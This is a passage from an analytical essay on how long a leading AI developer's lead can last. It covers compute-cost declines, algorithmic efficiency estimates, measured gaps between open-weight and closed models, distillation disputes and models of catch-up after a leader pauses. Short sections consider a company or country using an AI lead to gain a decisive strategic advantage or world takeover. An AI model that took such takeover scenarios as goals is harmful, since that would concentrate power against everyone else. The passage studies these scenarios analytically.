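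A single company would find it harder, although Davidson considers it surprisingly plausible. The company would need to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before losing that monopoly. If it started with $1 trillion of machines and factories that could reproduce themselves, it would need to double them every month for nine months to exceed the roughly $400 trillion everyone else owns. The government would have strong reasons to step in before then.

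Even a country that had outgrown the rest could lose its lead once technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson suggests it could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy available in the solar system, and it would still have that share after its rivals matched its technology.

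## How do falling costs shorten the time a lead lasts?

More compute lets the leader reach a new capability first, but the cost of reproducing that capability then starts to fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017. By 2021 it cost $5, so anyone who couldn't afford the 2017 price could reach the same accuracy by waiting.

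### Why the same capability gets cheaper

The same money buys more capability each year because both chips and algorithms improve. In the notation of Pilz and colleagues,

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Between 2006 and 2021, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which is 1.4-fold a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for the ImageNet task every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Together these make 3.6-fold a year, close to the 3.8-fold a year that turns $1,000 into $5 in four years.

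Newer estimates for language models are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's survey of the evidence, the best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year between 2012 and 2023. The survey also covers *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which links many tests to place models on one scale. Its main method gives a sixfold fall each year, while a direct search for newer models that matched older ones with less compute gives a tenfold fall.

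The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. The paper covers only models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of test scores, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold on a weighted average.

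| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct search | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, so each line is based on a few models, and one odd pair can produce an absurd rate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold.

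In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and attributed this to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. Excluding both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but didn't change the median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. The critic also forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year for one high score, so the two sides disagreed more about the method than the rate.

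MIRI also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress, which a single rate can combine. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how much improved algorithms raise the best capability anyone can reach. A rival trying to reach the leader's present level benefits from catch-up progress, which may be faster, partly because the rival can learn from an existing system.

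Running a finished model also gets cheaper, though there is less evidence for this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate, based on the prices of open models, that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. If chips still improved at their old rate of 1.4-fold a year, running costs would fall about 4.2-fold a year. A rival that can afford a tenth as many copies of a model as the leader runs today could then afford the leader's current number in 1.6 years.

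Individual price comparisons can suggest much faster falls. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models' prices on cyber tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, a similarly capable Chinese model released four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

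Much of the 45-fold fall in five months comes from comparing a cheap model with an expensive flagship, so it overstates how fast costs are falling. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared the same DeepSeek model with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability released the month before. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test.

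### The lag between two budgets

Say the leader spends B times as much on training as the rival, and both can use the same chips and algorithms. If falling costs multiply the effective compute that a fixed budget buys by f each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level when f^lag = B. This gives

lag = ln B / ln f

If costs fall by a factor of f each year, the time until the rival can afford what the leader can buy today is the forward lag from the first section, with the budget ratio as the lead ratio and ln f as the rival's growth rate. For a tenfold gap in budgets, the lag is 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year and 1.0 year if they fall tenfold.

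A rival whose spending also grows s-fold a year gets there sooner:

lag = ln B / (ln f + ln s)

| Yearly fall in cost | Tenfold budget gap | Hundredfold budget gap | Tenfold gap, rival's spending doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
| 50-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |

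Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year therefore puts the lag for a tenfold gap between seven months and more than three years. These estimates cover only software. Adding chips that improve 1.4-fold a year would shorten the one-year lag to about ten months, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about algorithms.

By the same formula, to keep a rival with a constant budget two years from matching the leader's present level, the leader must spend 9 times as much as the rival if costs fall threefold a year, 100 times as much if they fall tenfold, and 2,500 times as much if they fall fiftyfold. A leader that cannot raise that much money could instead try to slow the fall in the rival's costs, for example by keeping its own algorithms secret.

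### Cheaper for everyone

Falling costs help the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less money to reach each year, from a performance effect, in which the same amount of money buys better performance each year. They describe how a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual each become able to train a model with some "Capability X".

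Suppose the budgets of the large investor, the company and the individual initially buy 100, 10 and 1 units of effective compute, X requires 1,000 units, and costs fall tenfold a year. The large investor reaches X after one year, the company after two and the individual after three. By the third year, all three have X, but the large investor has 100,000 units, a hundred times what X requires, and the ratios between the three haven't changed.

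Falling costs don't change the catch-up time, because a shared fall in costs adds ln f to both sides' growth rates and the catch-up formula subtracts one rate from the other. If the leader starts with ten times the rival's budget and doubles its spending every year while the rival triples its own, the rival catches up after ln 10 / ln 1.5, or 5.7 years, however fast costs fall. But the forward lag does depend on costs. It is 2.1 years if they don't fall, one year if they fall threefold annually and eight months if they fall tenfold.

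As costs fall, more and more actors can afford any given capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems of a year earlier or less. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that governments monitoring large computing clusters therefore have to keep lowering the amount of compute that triggers oversight, and that monitoring probably becomes infeasible if a single consumer card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An actor with a millionth of the leader's compute lags by 12.6 years if costs fall threefold a year, six years if tenfold and 3.5 years if fiftyfold.

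Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant and everyone gets the same improvements, then relax both assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending quickly. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If only the leader can raise its spending this fast, its lead ratio grows even as its older capabilities spread.

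Leaders also keep more of their discoveries secret than they used to. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. If a leader's algorithms improved tenfold a year and only a threefold improvement reached the rival, a tenfold budget gap would produce a lag of 2.1 years instead of one. With constant budgets, the lead ratio would also more than triple every year.

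A rival doesn't have to train anything if the leader publishes its model for download. The rival's lagging budget then no longer delays its access to that model, although the rival still has to pay to run it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The lag formula assumes that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large developers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They first took a modern model and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move away from an older design, made training 7.9 times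 as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute used.

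Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest models of 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small training run of 10^16 operations, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than chips improved.

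The choice of baseline matters just as much for a rival. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A rival today already has the transformer, so it gains from this kind of progress only as fast as it can add compute. If all progress were like this, a rival with a constant budget would have to wait for cheaper chips. Compute per dollar has historically doubled every two years, and at that rate a tenfold gap would last 6.6 years.

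Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) also found that some improvements need scale when they trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Combining three techniques that help at every size made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Models trained with techniques that earlier work had associated with large models did worse than the baseline at the smallest sizes, and only matched it as they grew.

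One member of the team argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) that a lack of compute also makes such techniques harder to find. The example is a memory-saving method from 2019 that looked unimportant until models became large enough to run short of memory. Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms kept improving even as few developers could afford experiments at full scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most outsiders can get.

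Better public data, by contrast, may help a small rival more than it helps the leader. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per model. Overall efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold. Patel and Han think they probably missed gains that appear only in larger models. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

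The 6.6-year figure is best read as an extreme case. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude and didn't test changes in data or in training after the main run. Epoch AI also points out that AI improved in the year before its survey with little growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if nearly all gains depend on scale, and better data is a more likely cause.

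### Measured gaps

Measured gaps between leading developers and smaller ones are months long, but they would be years long if algorithmic gains mostly stayed with the biggest spenders. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones, so they don't directly measure how far a reckless rival is behind a cautious leader. They are also backward lags, meaning they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level.

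*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a broad index of capability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found that the gap on its capabilities index averaged four months from January to May 2026. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on tests of individual cyber skills. In simulated attacks on a whole network, which require a long series of steps, it matched one from just under seven months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the best American models.

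| Measured by | Trailing model | What the tests cover | Backward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | broad index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | broad index | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | open-weight models | furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4–7 months |
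| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | best open-weight model | broad index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | about 8 months |

These figures describe particular models at particular times. CAISI has since found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beats GLM-5.2 at developing cyber exploits, for example.

The gaps are shorter than differences in compute alone would suggest. Epoch AI's rough estimates put the training compute of Kimi K2.5 at about an eleventh of GPT-5's. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the lag formula gives about 13 months for an elevenfold difference in compute, and even at fiftyfold a year it gives more than seven. One pair of models proves little, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. But a follower can also shorten the lag by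 imitating the leader, which the formula leaves out.

### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests has the largest effect on the estimated gap. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models from two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including some that were not public, and estimated that the same model was eight months behind. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones.

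The size of the gap also depends on how much weight an index gives each field. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% on three mathematics competitions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and on difficult cyber challenges it scored 32% against 71%. An index weighted toward mathematics would therefore show a smaller gap than one weighted toward unfamiliar coding and cyber work. The choice of coding test matters too, since the scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test, were closer, at 74% and 81%. CAISI gives each of its five fields equal weight.

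Analysts also differ on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model is not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher raises Epoch's estimate of the average lag from four months to six.

The date of the measurement also matters, because a backward lag grows by one day every day until the trailing developer releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Raschka found a lag of 93 days in December because another 29 days had passed. An average over many days, like Epoch AI's, avoids this problem.

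All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Raschka and Epoch AI warn that closed developers may have better models they haven't released, in which case the true gap is longer. A cautious leader that tests its systems for months before releasing them would look closer to its rival than it is.

### What a steady lag means

A rival with a short lag is close behind the leader, but under steady growth it is gaining only if the lag is shrinking. If the lag stays at four months, the two are growing at the same rate and the rival never catches up.

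With both sides growing exponentially, the backward lag changes each year by

1 − g_R / g_L

years. A rival whose growth rate is 25% higher than the leader's therefore gains three months a year, and would close a four-month gap in 16 months. A lag that changed that fast would be easy to notice.

Broad indices show little sign that leads are getting shorter. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months, or eight points, in early 2026. In Raschka's comparison, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and in 2026 Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro 64. These figures don't suggest that open-weight developers as a group are improving much faster than closed ones.

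The cyber results come closer to showing a rival that is catching up. AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, and found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 and four to seven months for those it tested in 2026. The midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year, which would mean that open-weight developers were growing about 21% faster than closed ones. At that pace they would catch up in a little over two years.

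AISI cautioned that its result did not show whether open-weight developers could match the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, but it doesn't suggest that the gap was still closing.

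## Can a rival that grows by copying overtake the leader?

Copying could explain why Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 much sooner than the lag formula predicts. Epoch AI says a laboratory with little compute can get more out of it by inventing better methods, reproducing a leading laboratory's methods, or training its models on the outputs of a leading laboratory's models. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on outputs cuts the compute a laboratory needs several-fold. If the saving were fourfold, the formula would predict a lag of about five months for Kimi K2.5 instead of 13.

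Most people now use "distillation" to mean training on a stronger model's outputs, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Reproducing the leader's method is slower than distillation because the rival has to work out what the leader did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even a laboratory that understood a new model on the day it came out might need three months to train its own.

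Of these three approaches, only invention can take a rival past the leader. The other two are forms of diffusion, and they work only while the leader has something the rival lacks. Once the rival catches up, its growth falls to the rate its own research can sustain.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 essay on decisive strategic advantage that a leader could pull away by keeping its discoveries secret. In his model, several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

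Kokotajlo combined this model with a conjecture about how large a lead has to be. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Technology projects often have leads that long, so a secretive leader would only have to keep one for a few years.

A few months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The original essay had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hoards all its ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same, just as the distance between two identical cars grows when they accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. This is the earlier result for two sides with the same improvement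 coefficient and a positive feedback exponent.

Real projects share much of their progress. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research, which benefits its rival equally. In that case, the leader gets slightly further ahead, but the time its rival would need to reach the leader's current position shrinks dramatically.

For example, suppose the leader gains ten ideas a year, nine public and one of its own, while the rival gains only the nine public ones. If the leader is 27 ideas ahead, the rival needs three years to reach the leader's present total. If all research then runs ten times as fast for three years, the leader's own discoveries raise its lead to 57 ideas. But the rival gains 90 ideas a year at that pace, so it could reach the leader's new total in under eight months. Kokotajlo's conjecture requires a lead of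 three years at ten times the historical pace, so this leader would fall far short.

One commenter asked whether the advantage shouldn't depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called the original model "a bit janky". In the example, whether the leader's advantage grew would then depend on whether one measures the lead in ideas as a difference or a ratio. If the leader began with 100 ideas and the rival with 73, the difference doubled, but the leader's total fell from 1.37 times the rival's to 1.17 times.

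Kokotajlo still thinks one company could gain a decisive advantage if it does enough of the research, and suggests that 30% at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably suffice. Secrets may also be easier to keep when progress is fast, because there would be only months, instead of decades, for them to be stolen or leaked. Kokotajlo expects this to help the leader but doesn't know whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress.

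### How copying fades

The wind in Kokotajlo's analogy pushes both cars. A rival that copies directly from the leader gets a push of its own, which weakens as it gets closer. Gan models this with a capability index on which the rival is G points behind the leader. Each month the rival gains

a + δ · G

points. The first term, a, is the rival's own research. The second is diffusion, and δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader gains v points a month, the gap changes by

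v − a − δ · G

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the rival has been keeping pace with the leader, six months behind, so both gain 16.7 points a month. If 80% of the rival's gain comes from copying, then copying provides 13.3 points a month and its own research provides 3.3, which makes δ about 0.133. If the leader halts, the race goes as follows.

| Months after the halt | Gap | Rival's monthly gain from copying | Rival's monthly gain from own research |
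|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | less than 1 | almost 0 | 3.3 |

The rival takes 12 months to make as much progress as it had been making every six months. It closes 41 points of the gap in the first three months but only 12 in the last three, when there is little left to copy.

To find the catch-up time in general, add a/δ to the gap. With the leader halted, this sum shrinks at the steady rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap at the halt, and the rival catches up when it has fallen to a/δ. The ratio of these two values is 1 + δ · G₀/a, so

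T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ · G₀ / a

Here u is the rival's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt. In the example, u is 13.3/3.3, or 4, and T* is ln 5/0.133, or 12 months.

If the rival was keeping pace before the halt, the catch-up time depends only on its backward lag and the share of its progress that came from copying, s:

T* = backward lag · ln(1/(1 − s)) / s

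A leader that halts stays ahead for 1.4 times the lag if half of the rival's progress was copied, twice the lag if 80% was, and 3.2 times the lag if 95% was.

Diffusion therefore makes the forward lag depend on what the leader does next. The rival in the example will reach the leader's present level in six months if the leader carries on and in 12 months if it stops. Without diffusion, the rival would take the same time in both cases.

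### When the leader slows down instead of stopping

A leader that keeps moving keeps giving the rival something to copy, but it can also stay ahead indefinitely. The gap stops changing when the rival's total gain equals the leader's, which happens at

resting gap = (v − a) / δ

If v is larger than a, the resting gap is positive and the rival never reaches the leader. If the two are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If v is smaller than a, the rival eventually overtakes the leader.

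In the example, the rival's own research provides a fifth of the leader's original speed, so the leader could slow down by 80% and never lose first place. But slowing down that much would shrink its safety margin considerably. Even if it only halved its speed, the gap would settle at 37.5 points instead of 100, and if it later halted, it would stay ahead for only 6.9 months instead of 12. If it slowed to a tenth of its original speed, the rival would pass it after 16 months.

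The same equation can describe effective compute, A, if G is the logarithm of the lead ratio. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the rival's A and triples its own each year. The rival's own research would only double its A each year, but copying also closes the logarithmic gap at a rate of 0.4 per year. The rival's initial growth rate is therefore 0.69 + 0.4 · 2.30 = 1.61, or fivefold a year. The lead ratio never falls below about 2.8, but applying the exponential formula to the initial growth rates would give a crossing in 4.5 years.

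Copying makes the leader's position much worse if the rival is also the better inventor. If the rival's own research quadruples its A each year, as in the eight-year example, the same rate of copying lets it catch up after 3.6 years instead of 8.0, and it keeps pulling ahead after that. The rival's speed while it is behind doesn't show whether it is the better inventor.

If AI helps with research, a rival that reaches a higher level by copying will also do its own research faster. Gan includes this effect, so the rule for staying ahead compares the two sides' research speeds when they are equally capable. The leader could also copy from a rival that passed it, but Gan leaves this out. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese open models.

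### Gan's calibrated example

Gan's full model puts this rival into the scenario described earlier, which takes 18 months at full speed and ends when AI surpasses human scientists. The 18 months are a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that American developers have a raw lead of four to eight months over Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up if the Americans halted. It put the catch-up time above the raw lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

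Gan calculates that a rival six months behind would catch up in 12 months if copying closed 10.6% of the gap each month and provided 81% of the rival's initial progress. The 81% is inferred rather than measured, and it depends heavily on the lag. In the simpler version with constant speeds, a catch-up time of 12 months implies that copying provides 94% of the rival's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. These results can't confirm that copying matters so much, because Gan chose the model's values to fit an estimate that already assumed it.

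On these figures, the leader can stay ahead of the rival indefinitely while spending only about 0.86% of its compute on capability research. The share is this small because the calibrated rival's own research, at the same capability level and date, runs at only 13.1% of the leader's full speed. With a research elasticity of one half, the leader can match that speed with 0.131², or 1.7%, of its usual research compute. It normally spends half its compute on capability research, so this is about 0.86% of its total.

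A rival with a plausible amount of compute might invent faster than that. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. With an eleventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods, the rival's own research would run at 30% of the leader's speed, and the leader would need to use 4.5% of its compute for capability research. If the rival's methods were 1.5 times as productive, the leader would need to use about 10%. These shares are still far below one half, but they are 5 to 12 times Gan's figure.

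A leader that spent only the minimum would also barely stay ahead. In Gan's simulation, a leader that spends 0.85% takes 47 months instead of 18 to reach the final milestone, and the rival catches up just as the leader gets there. A leader that spends 0.5% loses its lead after about 20 months.

A leader that is overtaken can also regain the lead. In another of Gan's cases, the leader halts for 36 months and the rival passes it after 12. The rival then has nothing left to copy and slows down. When the leader restarts, compute has doubled six times, so its research runs eight times as fast as it would have at the start of the pause. It reaches the final milestone in month 39.6, ahead of the rival. But the rival had been in front for two years, and it might have used that lead to prevent the leader from restarting.

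The next table shows what happens when Gan makes the rival better at inventing but keeps it six months behind. The rival starts at the same speed in the first four rows, so an observer who knew only its lag and speed could not tell those rows apart. The last column gives the catch-up time if both sides pause for two years and then only the rival resumes.

| Rival's initial progress from copying | Rival's own research / leader's | Catch-up time after a halt | Catch-up time after a two-year joint pause |
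|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |

The rival in the last row has as much compute as the leader. It closes a six-month lag in less than six months because it has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress. The joint pause shortens every catch-up time because compute keeps growing during the pause. In this model, more compute speeds up the rival's own research but not its copying, so catch-up times fall by the largest percentage for the rivals that do the most research of their own.

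### Slowing the copying or slowing the research

A leader that wants more time can try to make copying harder, for example by guarding its algorithms and blocking accounts that collect its models' outputs. It can also try to slow the rival's own research, for example by limiting its access to chips. Gan's formula shows how much a small cut of either kind adds to the catch-up time after a halt:

- A 1% cut in the rival's own research adds about 1% of the backward lag.
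- A 1% cut in the rate of copying adds about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the backward lag.

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10% cut in either the rival's copying or its own research adds about 0.6 months. Cutting the copying adds more time if copying provides over about 80% of the rival's progress. Otherwise, cutting the research adds more.

In the full model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. These cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't estimate what they would cost, so the figures don't show which policy is better.

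Large cuts to copying have a different kind of effect from small ones. In the 100-point example, a rival that could copy nothing after the halt would need 30 months to catch up through its own research, while one that could only copy would keep getting closer without ever catching up. Only the rival's own research determines whether it can pass a leader that keeps advancing. Making copying harder widens the gap the two eventually settle at, but it doesn't change how fast the leader must advance to stay ahead.

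Less copying is worth more if the leader makes the change well before it halts. Once the gap has settled, the catch-up time after a halt is

T* = ln(v/a) / δ

In the example, the rival needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. If the leader halves the rate of copying on the day it stops, the rival needs 16.5 months. If the leader halves it years earlier and continues at full speed until it stops, the gap has time to double, and the rival needs 24 months. Halving the rival's own research also gives 16.5 months if it happens on the day the leader stops, but only 17 if it happens years earlier.

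Security could matter more than any of these figures suggest, because a rival that stole a finished model could close most of the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies can't yet keep out state-backed spies, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The project therefore thinks that a leader that slowed down while improving its security might end up with a larger lead at superhuman levels than one that raced ahead. But stolen knowledge can still take years to use. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

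A wide gap may not speed up copying as much as Gan's equation implies, either. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that its developers distilled from it. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 73% on a mathematics competition, close to the original's 80%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 29%. A rival that can only afford small models may be unable to copy much of what the leader's large models can do.

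### Is a fast rival copying or inventing?

Whether the leader can slow down and stay ahead depends on how well its rival would do on its own, and people who follow Chinese AI disagree about this. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories stay close by evading export controls on chips and by distilling American models. It says the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has an interest in stricter rules.

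In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges, 3.4 million of which Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

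Even if all of these accusations are true, they don't show how much of the rival's capability came from copying. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distilled data matters mostly in an early stage of training that teaches a model to reason in a new domain. This stage uses datasets on the order of a million prompts, so 3.4 million exchanges could be plenty. But a long period of further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through its own trial and error. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more of this training.

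*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that the big gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where training on another model's outputs can even be harmful. DeepSeek showed early on that a model could learn to reason this way without any distilled examples, though less efficiently. Chinese laboratories distil because it is cheaper, but they could instead pay experts in China to write examples, as American laboratories pay experts in the West. Zyphra also distils from other models, so its developer has a stake in the question too.

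Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert explains they learn from Claude's outputs during training. This is good evidence of distillation, but weak evidence of how much distillation helped.

Release dates can rule out particular claims of copying. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the allegation, some of whom pointed to the model's technical innovations. A rival can't have copied a method that the leader didn't have. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with original methods that save compute, although it thinks most notable inventions came from laboratories with more compute.

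Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Some of those experiments may be attempts to reproduce other people's methods, but a laboratory that only copied could skip most experiments, so the finding suggests that copying hasn't replaced research.

Test results are harder to interpret. *How far behind are open models* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the open ones were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A rival that copied answers without learning the underlying skill would lag further on private tests, but so would one that did all its own research and trained for well-known tests. Long tasks may be more revealing. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* explains that a model trained to imitate another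 tends to do badly over many steps because it hasn't learned to recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute did find a longer lag on simulated network attacks than on individual cyber skills, but Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute could also explain that.

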